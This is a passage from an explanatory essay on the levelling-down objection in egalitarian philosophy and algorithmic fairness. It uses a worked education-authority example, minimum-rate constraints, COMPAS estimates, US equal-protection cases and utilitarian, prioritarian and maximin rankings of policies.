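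The premise is disputed. Larry Temkin rejects it in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* because it conflicts with other ideals, such as people getting what they deserve. In *Equality or Priority?*, which he first gave as a lecture in 1991, Parfit concluded that the levelling down objection has great force but is not decisive. He also thought the premise was less convincing than the objection, and so did not help support it.

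### Two strengths of the principle

None of this counts against Z, because group A gains eight points under Z and so the person-affecting premise does not apply. Parfit imagines that all children are born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and that surgeons transplant one eye from each sighted baby to its twin. He was inclined to think this policy justified, even though the babies cannot consent. The transplants resemble Z because the loss gives someone else their sight, whereas blinding the sighted resembles Y.

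People who say that an algorithm should do no harm might therefore mean either of two principles. The stronger one is that no group's expected outcome may fall below the baseline, which is a do-no-harm constraint with a tolerance of zero. The weaker one is that no group may fall below the baseline unless another group gains. An algorithm that minimises the gap picks X under the stronger principle, but picks Z under the weaker one, which permits both. The levelling-down objection supports only the weaker principle.

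Researchers do not always distinguish between the two principles. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, study a lender whose decisions change its applicants' credit scores over time. They describe a "no-harm" principle, which they credit to a 2020 paper by Martinez and colleagues. A lender violates it by lowering one group's average score for the sake of equality without raising any other group's. This is the weaker principle, and they add that helping a disadvantaged group often requires some change to the scores of the advantaged one. Under their formal definition, however, a group is harmed if its expected score is lower than it would be under the policy that is best for the lender, even if another group gains. They describe settings of their method that guarantee no such harm to one group or to both.

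The weaker principle also needs careful wording. Suppose the authority could adopt X and Y together. Tutoring would raise A to 44 and closing the course would lower B to 54, leaving a gap of 10 points. One group loses and another gains, so the combination satisfies the weaker principle as stated above. But A's gain comes entirely from the tutoring, so B's loss does not help A.

A better version excludes a plan if some group falls below its baseline and another feasible plan would leave that group better off without leaving any group worse off. This rules out combining X and Y, because X alone gives A the same 44 per cent and leaves B at 60. Z is allowed because no other policy gets A to 48. Unlike Pareto efficiency, the test also permits X, because X leaves no group below its baseline.

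### Equality by default

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness methods for prediction models routinely do what the authority would do by adopting X and Y together. Their example is an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer. It has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, meaning it identifies a smaller share of those who will develop the disease. Wrongly labeling a patient "low risk" is the worse error, because that patient gets no follow-up, while a patient wrongly labeled "high risk" has some unnecessary scans.

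The developers can find more cancers by changing Black patients' least certain "low risk" labels to "high risk", but this also causes more false alarms. At some point there are too many false alarms, and a gap between Black and white patients may still remain. The developers can then close it by changing some white patients' labels from "high risk" to "low risk".

Suppose that 100 patients in each group will develop lung cancer, and the system at first identifies 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients. Changing Black patients' labels raises the number of Black patients identified to 70. The last step, changing white patients' labels, lowers the number of white patients identified to 70. That makes recall equal, but ten more white patients miss the follow-up they need, and no additional Black patient receives it.

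This result can occur without any developer intending it. Most fairness measures require only that some rate, such as recall or the share of people selected, be equal across groups. They don't specify what the rate should be, so selecting everybody and selecting nobody both produce equal selection rates. Among systems that meet the requirement, developers usually choose the most accurate. Changing the labels a model assigns with the least confidence reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such labels. The most accurate way to equalize the rates is therefore to raise one group's rate and lower the other's until they meet. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing labels assigned with more confidence, which would reduce accuracy further.

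Developers then tend to report the remaining gap as a single number, which conceals whether any group lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the overall pattern "strict egalitarianism by default". Strict egalitarians hold that only equality matters in a distribution, a view few philosophers defend. Developers act as if they held it because their measures track only equality. In the paper's tests, widely used fairness software lowered the better-off group's rate.

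People who reject equality as a goal can still build a system that levels down if they require groups to be equal on a less egalitarian measure. Some measures based on sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough, use the share of each group that is above a threshold. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) observes that requiring these shares to be equal may lower the share in every group.

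Levelling down may also hurt the worse-off group in ways that the chosen measure misses. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Jackson, Mississippi, which was ordered to desegregate its public swimming pools and closed them all instead. The Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access to public pools, but the city had made clear that it would rather have no pools than shared ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that someone who brings a discrimination claim usually wants to be included in a benefit and gains nothing when everyone loses it.

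### Minimum rate constraints

The remedy that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose is to replace equality with a minimum. Let rₖ(f) be the chosen rate for group k under model f, for example recall. A standard fairness method requires that rₖ(f) = rₗ(f) for every pair of groups k and l. A minimum rate constraint requires instead that

rₖ(f) ≥ ρ, for every group k

where ρ is the lowest rate that the developers consider acceptable. Lowering a group's rate can help to satisfy the equality but can never help to satisfy the minimum. In the invented cancer example, a minimum recall of 70 per cent requires the change for Black patients and gives no reason to touch the labels of white patients.

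They demonstrated the method on American census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. An ordinary model gave women a positive prediction much less often than men. Enforcing equal rates raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. Setting a minimum rate instead raised the women's rate to the same level without changing the men's, so lowering the men's rate had not helped women. A higher minimum then brought the women's rate up to the men's. However, levelling up typically reduces accuracy more for the same degree of equality.

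This solution works because developers can let a prediction model label as many people "high risk" as they like. An agency with a fixed budget can't do the same, as the example of rides to court showed. If a clinic can follow up only a certain number of patients, the same fall in white patients' recall may mean that follow-up has moved from them to another group. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that when resources are limited, a larger share for one group means a smaller share for another, and that fairness methods typically lack information about how much there is to share.

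A minimum rate does not by itself stop a group that starts well above it from losing. Mittelstadt and colleagues limit such losses only by the weaker principle, which allows a reduction for one group if it is causally necessary to improve the situation of another. Their case against levelling down, the most detailed in the literature on algorithms, does not support a ban on transfers.

### Fixing the total

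In online advertising, a rule against levelling down can transfer views of an advertisement from one group to another. As part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta introduced a system intended to make the people who see a housing advertisement resemble the people eligible to see it. The advocacy group Upturn warns in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) that Meta could meet the system's targets by showing an advertisement less often to the group that sees it more, without showing it more often to the other, because there is no requirement about the total number of times it is shown. This is a warning about what the targets permit, not evidence that Meta has done it.

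*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) uses a simulation to examine when a platform would find it profitable to equalise two groups by making one worse off without helping the other. For each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the platform chooses between a valuable advertisement, such as one for a job, and whatever else it could show. In one scenario, men and women are equally likely to click on the job advertisement, but other advertisers pay more to reach women, so the platform shows the job advertisement to a larger share of men. If it has to equalise the two groups and the price difference is large, its most profitable response is to show the advertisement to fewer men and no more women. When the difference is larger still, it shows the advertisement to nobody.

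Baumann's solution is to require the platform to show the job advertisement as many times as it would have without the fairness rule. The platform can then no longer reach equality by showing it less, so women see it more often. Because the total is the same, men must see it less often. The requirement replaces something like Y with something like Z, which satisfies the weaker principle but violates the stronger one.

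### Harming and failing to benefit

To rule out Z as well, a defender of the stronger principle can appeal to the common view that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to benefit them. This view is plausible in the kind of case Parfit describes, where a natural process threatens to kill many people and the only way to save them is to kill one person. Many people believe that killing the one would be wrong, even though many deaths are a worse outcome than one. If a similar rule governs public policy, A's gain of eight points cannot justify B's loss of five, and the authority should help A without lowering the results of B's students.

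Parfit doubts that this reasoning extends to redistribution. The objection to killing one person to save many is that it violates that person's right not to be injured and uses their death as a means. He imagines resources that fall from the sky like manna, and a wind that blows more of them to some people than to others. Redistributing the extra manna would not injure anyone or use anyone as a means. The people who had more could complain only if the manna already belonged to them, and it does not belong to them just because it landed on them.

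Experienced teachers are not a windfall, but B's students did nothing to earn them. The stronger principle therefore needs an argument that B has a claim to keep them, and the case against Z is only as strong as that claim. Families may have chosen where to live because of those teachers, or the authority may have promised that they would stay. Parfit grants that claims of this kind may have some force within an existing scheme. They carry less weight when an authority writes a rule for allocating teachers, because it is then deciding what the scheme should be.

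A more practical reason for caution is that the causal model may be wrong. If the authority moves the teachers and A's pass rate does not rise, it will have lowered B's results and helped nobody, so Z will have been accidental levelling down rather than a transfer. The stronger principle protects B from that mistake. This argument weakens as the evidence for A's gain improves, so it supports requiring good evidence before a transfer more than it supports a permanent ban.

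A tolerance of zero would forbid a policy that lowered B by a tenth of a point and raised A by twenty. Anyone defending that result would have to hold that no gain to A, however large, could justify any loss to B. Many people who think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to benefit would reject that claim, and they could choose a small negative tolerance instead.

Critics of the stronger principle may reply that refusing to move the teachers is itself harmful, because 44 per cent of A's students pass under X, when 48 per cent could have passed under Z. Defenders answer that X leaves A four points above the baseline, so the authority has benefited A by less than it might have but has not harmed it. Z, however, would put B below the baseline. A rule against harm needs this distinction because each of the four policies leaves some group worse off than another policy would. W leaves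 A three points short of what it would get under Z, and Z leaves B thirteen points short of what it would get under W. If every such shortfall were a harm, the rule would forbid all four policies.

Whether leaving the experienced teachers in B's schools harms A or merely fails to help it depends on what the authority has already done. If chance had placed the teachers there, leaving them might merely fail to help A. But the authority assigned them, and if it renews the assignments every year, it acts each time. The original assignment may also have been unjust to A, which would give A reason to reject it as the baseline. In discussing the philosopher John Rawls, Parfit uses a broader sense of harm, in which an inequality harms the worst-off group if that group could have been better off without it. In that sense, the existing assignment harms A if a more equal one would raise A's pass rate.

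The distinction is easiest to apply when the authority has something new to give out. If it hires ten more teachers and sends them all to A's schools, B's students miss a possible benefit but keep the teachers they had. As long as B's pass rate does not fall, that choice satisfies even the stronger principle.

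## The view that lowering an outcome can be justified to close a gap

Some egalitarians accept the conclusion that proponents of the levelling-down objection consider absurd. They hold that policy Y, which closes group B's advanced course and helps nobody, makes things better in one respect because it reduces B's unfair lead over A. Few of them would adopt Y. Other egalitarians defend making the better-off group worse off only where this helps the worse-off group, either because the two groups compete for the same rewards or because a wide gap damages the worse-off group's standing in society.

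### Unfairness that is bad for nobody

In reply to the objection, Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that undeserved inequality is bad because it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. He also looks for counterexamples to the objection's person-affecting premise, which he calls "the Slogan".

Suppose that in one afterlife saints fare at a level of 80 and sinners at 20, as their lives on earth deserve. In another, saints are still at 80 but sinners are at 90. Nobody is worse off in the second, so the Slogan implies that it is in no respect worse. Most people would disagree, because the sinners now fare better than the saints.

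In another case, which Temkin takes from Parfit, a generation can either have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Waiting would produce different children, so those born under the wasteful policy would otherwise never have existed. The policy is therefore not worse for them, and it is better for their parents. Yet most people think the wasteful policy is the worse choice.

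Defenders can restrict the Slogan to choices that do not affect who exists, but the saints and sinners example remains a problem. They can also say that injustice is always bad for someone, even when that person's life is no worse in any other way. Temkin answers that egalitarians can then say the same about inequality, so the Slogan no longer counts against egalitarianism. The philosopher Marc Ramsay replies that freedom, rights and virtue can all be understood through their effects on persons, while equality of outcome cannot. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) gives up the Slogan and bases the objection on a distinction between ideals that tie value to individuals in a particular way and ideals that do not. This distinction might separate desert, which concerns what one person has done and received, from equality, which concerns a relation between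 people.

If Temkin's reply succeeds, it removes an objection to valuing equality for its own sake, but it does not establish how much equality is worth. Temkin thinks that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, but that blinding the rest would still be wrong: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Other ideals also have terrible implications when pursued alone. Someone who cared only about total welfare would have to torture an innocent person if enough others each gained a little from it.

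Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that the objection still limits people who value both equality and welfare, because on one way of measuring how bad inequality is, they can give equality only minimal weight. A similar limit can arise in the education authority's case if the authority scores each policy by the average pass rate minus λ times the gap. Y lowers the average by 3 points and the gap by 6, so it beats doing nothing once λ exceeds 0.5. If group B contained only a tenth of the students, its six-point loss would lower the average by 0.6, and Y would beat doing nothing once λ exceeded 0.1. An egalitarian who never wants to prefer levelling down to inaction must therefore give the gap very little weight when the better-off group is small.

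If the two groups are equal in size and all four policies are available, Y is not the best policy at any weight, because Z has both a higher average and a narrower gap. Z scores highest once λ exceeds about 0.31. Valuing equality for its own sake therefore leads this authority to a transfer, and to levelling down only if it has no better way to narrow the gap and gives the gap a large weight.

### A principle of equality that favours gains for everyone

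Some egalitarians deny that a principle of equality must treat levelling down as good in any respect. On what they call a common good conception, the ideal is for everyone to have an equal share of the total from the feasible distribution with the highest average. A distribution is more unjust the further it is from this ideal, and distance must be measured so that a distribution is less unjust than any alternative that is worse for someone and better for nobody.

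Among the authority's policies, W has the highest average, 56.5, so the ideal is for both groups to pass at that rate. A simple measure of distance from this ideal adds up how far each group falls short of 56.5. It leaves out B's excess, because counting that would make W more unjust than X, although both groups do better under W. The total shortfall is 10 points for Z, 11.5 for W, 12.5 for X, 16.5 for the baseline and 19 for Y. On this measure, Y is further than the baseline from equality, properly understood, so the principle gives no reason to adopt it.

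The principle supports Z, which lowers B to raise A. But it ranks W above X, even though W widens the gap and X narrows it. Someone who objects to the gap itself may reasonably doubt that this is still a principle of equality. Its defenders can reply that the gap matters because it shows that A has less than an equal share of what everyone could have had.

### Goods whose worth depends on rank

Lowering the outcomes of the best-off can also help other people directly when the good is positional. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift (2006) define a good as positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in its distribution. Rank among singers is an example. The soprano Maria Callas demanded a dollar more than the second-highest-paid singer at any opera house where she performed. Freiman (2014) observes in *Priority and Position* that no increase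 in pay for everyone could have satisfied both Callas and a rival who wanted the same thing.

Their main example is education as a means of getting a job. A degree is worth more to an applicant when fewer rivals have one, so reducing the education of people at the top may improve the prospects of everyone below them. Someone who cares about how well the worst-off live, but not about equality itself, then has a reason to make that reduction. Brighouse's summary of an earlier version of the argument, in *More on Positional Goods* (2004), adds that levelling down may be justified because it makes a competition fairer.

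Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 students, all of whom want one of 80 university places. Forty students in B have taken the advanced course, and the university admits them first. It fills the other 40 places by lottery among the remaining 160 students, who each have a one in four chance. A can expect 25 places and B 55. If the authority closes the course and the university fills every place by lottery, each group can expect 40.

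| Advanced course | How the university chooses | Places, A | Places, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Course-takers first, then lottery | 25 | 55 |
| Closed | Lottery | 40 | 40 |
| Closed | Interviews that favour B as much as the course did | 25 | 55 |
| Open | Lottery | 40 | 40 |

An authority that recorded only who had taken the course would see levelling down, because B loses 40 qualifications and A gains none. But the closure also transfers 15 university places from B to A. A do-no-harm constraint on places would still forbid the closure, because it rules out B's loss regardless of who gains. The weaker principle, which permits a loss needed for another group's gain, might allow it.

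The third row shows how the argument can fail. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs. If their education becomes more equal but their ranking stays the same, the same three people get the jobs and nobody gains. If their education becomes exactly equal, employers have to choose some other way and may still pick the same three people. Tyssedal concludes that levelling down a positional good does not in general benefit those with less of it, and that the chance of doing better under an unknown selection method is too slight to count as a benefit.

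This is a good objection to the claim that levelling always helps someone. It is weaker where the authority knows what will replace the old ranking. A student in A whose chance of a place rises from 25 to 40 per cent gains substantially. But an agency cannot infer that gain from education being positional. It needs a causal model that predicts who will get the places.

Freiman raises a different problem, which is that levelling may defeat its own purpose if a less educated workforce creates fewer jobs. It might, for instance, open five jobs to less educated people but prevent the creation of six others that they would have had. A growing economy might also give them better jobs without changing their rank. Freiman does not claim to settle how often either happens, which is an empirical question.

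In the last row of the table, the authority keeps the course open, and the university stops giving priority to students who have taken it. A gets the same 40 places. B loses 15 places, so the change is still a transfer, but 40 students in B get to learn the advanced material. *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass, 2023) discusses changes of this sort, such as requiring employers to consider only the qualifications that a job needs. Where such a change is possible, closing the course harms B more than is necessary to help A.

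### Which resources are positional

Legal representation is largely positional when two parties oppose each other in court, since a better lawyer on one side makes the other side's lawyer worth less. An examination result is positional if the examiners pass a fixed share of candidates. If they pass everyone who reaches a fixed standard, a student in A passes or fails regardless of how students in B do, although the certificate may later become positional when employers compare applicants.

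A correct cancer diagnosis has value because it leads to treatment, and its value to one patient does not rise when a clinic misses another patient's tumour. Brighouse and Swift call health a "latent" positional good because a healthier person may win a job over a less healthy one. Withholding diagnoses for that reason would give a small competitive advantage more weight than the patient's life. Similarly, a supportive housing unit keeps its tenant off the street however well other people live, so removing the tenant and leaving the unit empty helps nobody.

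Housing units are still scarce, which can cause confusion because the economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional goods" in 1976, used it for goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply. Tyssedal suggests replacing Brighouse and Swift's concept with Hirsch's and adding plainer labels, such as "fixed supply goods", to show which kind of good a writer means. When a resource is scarce but its value does not depend on rank, an agency can help one group by giving it what another group loses, but destroying the resource helps only where its value depends on rank.

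In *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy*, Brighouse and Swift (2008) accept that a strictly egalitarian principle supports levelling down and that developing people's talents is good in itself. They rank educational equality below two other aims: improving the lives of people with the worst prospects, and protecting close relationships between parents and children. They would reject compulsory schooling for twelve hours a day from the age of two and a half, even if it made opportunities nearly equal.

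Brighouse and Swift's first aim permits a better education for some children if the less advantaged are likely to benefit. Whether they benefit depends on the society. Highly educated people might become public servants who serve the poor, or they might use their earnings to outbid the poor. Brighouse and Swift mention wealthy Londoners who buy second homes in rural Wales and drive up prices for the families who live there. They add that an inequality may be unfair even when it benefits the less advantaged, and that we should ask why nobody can provide the benefit without the inequality. In education, they think the reason is often that some people are unwilling to give up resources for other people's children.

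This position, when applied to Y, usually counts against closing the course. It supports closure only if the authority can show that A's students gain from it and that their gain outweighs the learning B's students lose, and only if no change to admissions would achieve the same gain with less harm.

### Standing and power

A gap may also make a group worse off even if the group loses no particular competition. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill argues that we must explain the different ways inequality can be bad before we can say where principles of equality apply. Relational egalitarians think the main harm is to people's standing, because an unequal society treats some members as inferiors or gives others power over them.

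Adam Smith observed that a labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Cass suggests that a smartphone, a credit card and an address are the equivalents today. As a society gets richer, people may need more to be taken seriously, so someone whose income stays the same can lose standing. This is objectionable even if that person never feels ashamed, because exclusion also deprives people of jobs, friends and influence. Cass quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that avoiding stigma can be a reason to eliminate the benefits of the better-off even if nobody can transfer them to the worst-off.

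Such a policy would look like levelling down if the agency measured only income or pass rates. If standing also counts as an outcome, the policy is a kind of transfer, because one group gives up income and the other gains respect. To defend it, the agency would need evidence that narrowing the gap changes how people treat one another. It is hard to believe that the fall in B's pass rate under Y would by itself give students in A a more equal place in society.

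Freiman doubts that the rich must lose wealth for poorer people to gain self-respect, because people compare themselves in many different ways. A philosopher cares about publications and an athlete about championships, and a richer society can support more clubs, leagues and professions in which people can excel. Cass answers that economic growth cannot create more civic status, a person's standing as a citizen, because it is a relative position, like first place in a race. Success in a quiz league would also hardly compensate someone whom officials treated as a second-class citizen.

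Cass notes that for goods such as wealth and education, the concern is with gaps that are too large, whereas with votes any inequality may be objectionable. For an agency allocating teachers, the relational argument would therefore support capping the disparity more readily than minimizing it. Once the gap is below the cap, the argument gives no reason to lower anyone's outcome.

Relational egalitarians can also oppose lowering the best outcomes to close a gap. According to Brighouse and Swift, Elizabeth Anderson wants everyone to have an education that lets them deal with one another as equals in public life, and she rejects levelling down because educated people can serve others. Her ideal sets a higher standard for the education of future elites, who must learn to understand the people they will have power over.

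### Judging an algorithm by its effect on inequality

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) criticise the many definitions of fairness that require an algorithm to treat people of equal "merit" equally, where merit is whatever the decision-maker wants, such as productivity or a low risk of reoffending. If an employer could predict productivity perfectly and hired only to maximise profit, its decisions would be fair under these definitions, however unequal the result. The definitions also ignore inequality within groups and inequality that exists outside the algorithm. Kasy and Abebe propose asking instead how an algorithm affects inequality across the whole population.

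In one of their examples, there are two groups, and members of the richer one already have an extra unit of income from elsewhere. A job adds one unit for whoever gets it. The employer receives a subsidy for hiring members of the poorer group and hires all of them, along with the productive members of the richer group. When the subsidy ends, the employer hires only productive people. The algorithm becomes fair by the standard of equal merit, but the variance of income rises from about 0.19 to 0.5. The unproductive members of the poorer group lose their jobs and no other worker gains. Introducing the subsidy, rather than ending it, would level up at the expense of whoever pays for it.

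Whether Kasy and Abebe's approach leads to lowering anyone's outcome depends on how the agency measures inequality. Each measure gives every person an implicit weight, which is how much the measure changes when that person's outcome rises slightly. If the measure is the difference between the averages of two equally large groups, a point lost by someone in the higher group counts as much as a point gained by someone in the lower one, and the algorithm will level down. If the agency instead maximises the average of the square root of each person's outcome, all the weights are positive. Someone at 40 then counts about 1.2 times as much as someone at 60, and a loss that benefits nobody always lowers the score. Kasy and Abebe allow either sort of measure, so their argument for looking at outcomes does not settle the choice between Y and X.

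Their study of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used to predict reoffending, includes an example of lowering an outcome. They estimated how long defendants would spend in jail if Black defendants' scores were one point lower and white defendants' scores one point higher. The estimates rely on the strong assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, the score is unrelated to other influences on jail time.

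| | Black defendants, days in jail | White defendants, days in jail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual scores | 53.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Adjusted scores | 49.1 | 36.9 | 12.2 |

The gap narrows by about 11 days. Just under 4 of those days come from shorter stays for Black defendants and more than 7 from longer stays for white defendants. A court does not have a fixed amount of jail time to distribute, and nothing in the estimates suggests that Black defendants go home earlier because white defendants stay longer. Lowering only the Black defendants' scores would have brought them the same benefit and left a gap of about 19.7 days. Roughly two thirds of the narrowing was therefore levelling down. Kasy and Abebe present the scenario to show that fairness and equality can conflict, and do not recommend it as a policy.

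They also ask who gets to choose the algorithm's objective. One can infer from an existing allocation the weights that would make it the best choice, and they treat these weights as a measure of each group's effective power. Suppose tutoring costs the same for every student and would raise pass rates by 4 points in group A and 8 in group B. An authority that tutors only A is acting as if a point for A were worth at least twice as much as a point for B, while one that tutors only B is acting as if it were worth at most twice as much.

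Bynum and colleagues draw on this work but consider an agency whose goal is to reduce inequality, so their method treats the decision-maker's objective and the measure of inequality as the same. It doesn't cover agencies whose objectives reflect the influence of the better-off group. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more generally that an algorithm's harms have to be assessed in its organisational and political context. An authority might, for example, adopt a strict do-no-harm constraint because B's parents are better organised than A's. That would be a reason to distrust how the authority chose the constraint, but B's loss under Y would still help nobody.

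### Equal treatment by withdrawing a benefit

American courts have long accepted that a government can cure unequal treatment by taking a benefit away from everyone. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the closure of the public pools in Jackson, Mississippi. The majority reasoned that the city had no constitutional duty to run pools and had closed them to Black and white residents alike, and it held that the city's motives were not grounds for striking down the closure. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that closing the pools to avoid integration expressed an official view that Black people were unfit to associate with white people.

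*Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) concerned a temporary rule that reduced the Social Security benefits of some retired men but exempted women in the same position. Congress had provided that if a court struck down the exemption, women's benefits would be reduced too, so Robert Mathews, who brought the case, could not win any money. The Court still let the case proceed, reasoning that discrimination can injure people by marking them as inferior and that withdrawing the favoured group's benefit can remedy that injury. It then upheld the exemption because the exemption protected women who had planned their retirement under the earlier law.

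In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Court struck down a rule that made it easier for unmarried American mothers than for unmarried American fathers to pass citizenship to children born abroad. Courts usually extend a benefit to the excluded group, but the Court instead applied the stricter requirement to mothers as well from then on, because it thought Congress would have preferred that. Luis Morales-Santana, who had challenged the rule, did not get citizenship from the ruling.

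The legal scholar Deborah Brake criticised the courts' general approach in *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off* (2004). She argues that equality law should protect a right to equal concern as well as identical treatment, and that withdrawing a benefit can repeat the original insult. Jackson's closure of its pools is the clearest example. Levelling down can also discourage people from challenging discrimination, since they may win nothing for themselves and be resented by everyone who loses the benefit.

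*Heckler* gives a relational reason for withdrawing a benefit, because a person gains something when the law stops marking them as inferior, even if they receive no money. In *Morales-Santana* the choice of remedy depended on what Congress would have wanted, so the case shows that the law may permit levelling down but not that it is worthwhile. All three cases concern rules or services that treated people differently because of their race or sex. A difference in average results, such as the gap between A and B, can exist without such a rule. If the authority had barred A's students from the advanced course, closing it to everyone would at least end the exclusion. Admitting A's students would also end it, and would let students in both groups take the course.

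## The view that losses should be weighed against gains

An authority can also weigh losses against gains. Policy Z moves experienced teachers to group A's schools, so A gains eight points and B loses five. The authority then has to decide how much a point for A is worth compared with a point for B. As long as it gives both groups' outcomes some positive weight, it will reject policy Y, which lowers B's outcomes and helps nobody, without needing a special rule against levelling down.

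### Three ways to rank the policies

Utilitarians add up everyone's outcomes and count each person equally. If group k makes up a share sₖ of the population and has an expected outcome of μₖ, the utilitarian score is

U = Σₖ sₖ μₖ

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Parfit, who called this the Priority View, stressed that it is about how badly off people are, not how they compare with others, so a narrower gap has no value of its own. The prioritarian score is

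P = Σₖ sₖ g(μₖ)

where g rises with the outcome, but more slowly at higher levels. A common choice is g(μ) = μ^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or log μ when ε is 1. The number ε sets the strength of the priority. At zero, the score is the same as the utilitarian one. At 1, a point for a group at 40 per cent counts 1.5 times as much as a point for a group at 60, and at 6 it counts about 11 times as much. (Strictly, prioritarians care about individuals, so a score based on group averages overlooks the students in B who are badly off.)

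Maximin looks only at the group with the lowest outcome:

M = minₖ μₖ

The table converts each score into the pass rate that would be equally good if both groups had it.

| Policy | Utilitarian | Prioritarian, ε = 1 | Prioritarian, ε = 6 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 49.0 | 44.8 | 40 |
| W | 56.5 | 55.3 | 50.5 | 45 |
| X | 52 | 51.4 | 48.6 | 44 |
| Y | 47 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 40 |
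| Z | 51.5 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 48 |

W, which raises both groups but widens the gap, ranks first unless the priority is very strong, with Z overtaking it when ε reaches about 5.5. Maximin ranks Z first. It ranks Y level with the baseline because it gives B's outcome no weight while B is ahead. The usual fix is to break ties by comparing the next-lowest group, which puts the baseline ahead of Y.

One can also make the comparison without choosing a function g. Let a point for A have weight a and a point for B have weight b. Switching from W to Z gives A three more points and takes thirteen from B, so Z is better only if 3a > 13b, that is, if a point for A counts more than 13/3 (about 4.3) times as much as a point for B. Y differs from the baseline only in B's six-point loss, so it scores 6b lower than the baseline at any positive weights.

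### The price of a loss

None of these rules refers to a baseline. B's 55 per cent under Z counts the same whether B started at 60 or at 50. Someone who thinks that losing a thing is worse than never having had it can add a further price, λ, so that each point by which a group falls below its baseline counts λ times as much as a point gained. Compared with the baseline, W then scores 5a + 8b and Z scores 8a − 5λb, so Z is better when

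a/b > (8 + 5λ)/3

If λ is 1, the threshold is 13/3, as before. It rises to 6 if λ is 2 and to more than 19 if λ is 10. As λ grows without limit, even the smallest loss outweighs any gain, which is equivalent to a do-no-harm constraint with a tolerance of zero.

The constraint gives B's outcome no weight above the baseline and infinite weight below it. A negative tolerance only moves the level at which this change happens. With a tolerance of −2, the first two points of B's loss don't count at all, whereas an authority that weighed losses against gains would count them and might accept a third if A gained enough.

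How much benefit the constraint rules out depends on the alternatives. An authority that wants the smallest gap would choose Z, moving the teachers, but the constraint makes it choose X, the tutoring for group A. A's pass rate is then four points lower than under Z and B's is five points higher, which even a utilitarian would accept. If moving the teachers raised A's pass rate to 60 per cent instead of 48, the authority would still have to choose X, although A's pass rate would then be sixteen points lower than under Z and B's still only five points higher.

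A ban does have a practical advantage, since anyone can check whether an allocation complies with it. An agency that must state λ may face lobbying over the number or pick whichever number gives the result it already wanted.

### Letting a fairness measure set the weights

Viviano and Bradic argue that weights fixed in advance would be hard to justify to the public. Their method picks the least unfair of the Pareto-efficient policies and produces the weights as part of the result.

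Let V₁ and V₀ be the two groups' average gains from a policy. For any number α between 0 and 1, the policy with the highest value of αV₁ + (1 − α)V₀ is efficient, because an alternative that helped one group without hurting the other would have scored higher. Trying every α finds all the efficient policies if the agency can mix policies, for example by giving people a chance of treatment. If the agency must choose from a short fixed list, this method can miss some. For example, a policy that left A at 46 and B at 62 would be efficient alongside W and Z, but at every α either W or Z would score higher.

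The algorithm estimates the effects from past data and computes the best weighted total at about √n evenly spaced values of α, where n is the number of people in the data set. It then looks for the policy with the lowest unfairness among those that come close to the best total for at least one α. The margin for "close" shrinks as the data set grows.

They applied the method to 335 finalists, about a quarter of them women, for a programme that trains North American undergraduates to start companies. The outcome was whether a person worked in the start-up after the programme ended, and the policy could admit at most 150 people. The table shows results for policies based on characteristics such as the applicant's subject, experience and region.

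| Rule | Women, % | Men, % | Weight on women's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 37.6 | 27.2 | 0.27 |
| Highest total, ignoring gender, with women gaining at least as much as men | 33.1 | 26.5 | 0.27 |
| Least unfair efficient policy: envy | 37.6 | 27.2 | 0.38 |
| Least unfair efficient policy: men's chance of a place minus women's | 43.2 | 22.4 | 0.85 |
| Least unfair efficient policy: size of the difference in chances | 43.3 | 20.8 | 0.92 |

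The second row supports Viviano and Bradic's main complaint about fairness constraints. Requiring the policy to ignore gender and benefit women at least as much as men left both groups worse off than maximising the total. Their own method avoids this, but its results depend heavily on how unfairness is measured. Minimising "envy", the amount by which one gender would do better with the other's characteristics and treatment, gave the same outcomes as maximising the total. Minimising the difference in the chance of a place raised the women's rate by about six points and lowered the men's by five or six. With only about 87 women in the data, differences of this size are uncertain.

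Anyone who uses the method still has to defend a weight. An agency that adopted the last policy would be giving women's average outcome a weight of 0.92, and a man who missed a place could reasonably ask why. The education authority would also have to defend its weight. If it measures unfairness by the gap in pass rates, the method picks Z, and choosing Z treats a point for A as worth more than 4.3 points for B, even if the authority would not have agreed to that rate beforehand.

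A fairness requirement may worsen the average outcome only slightly and still harm some people badly. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* tested its method on Swiss records of unemployed people whom the state could assign to various job programmes. Making the assignments independent of sensitive characteristics reduced average employment only slightly. However, some types of jobseeker gained and others lost, mostly among people whose ties to the labour market were already weak.

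### Scrubbers at power plants

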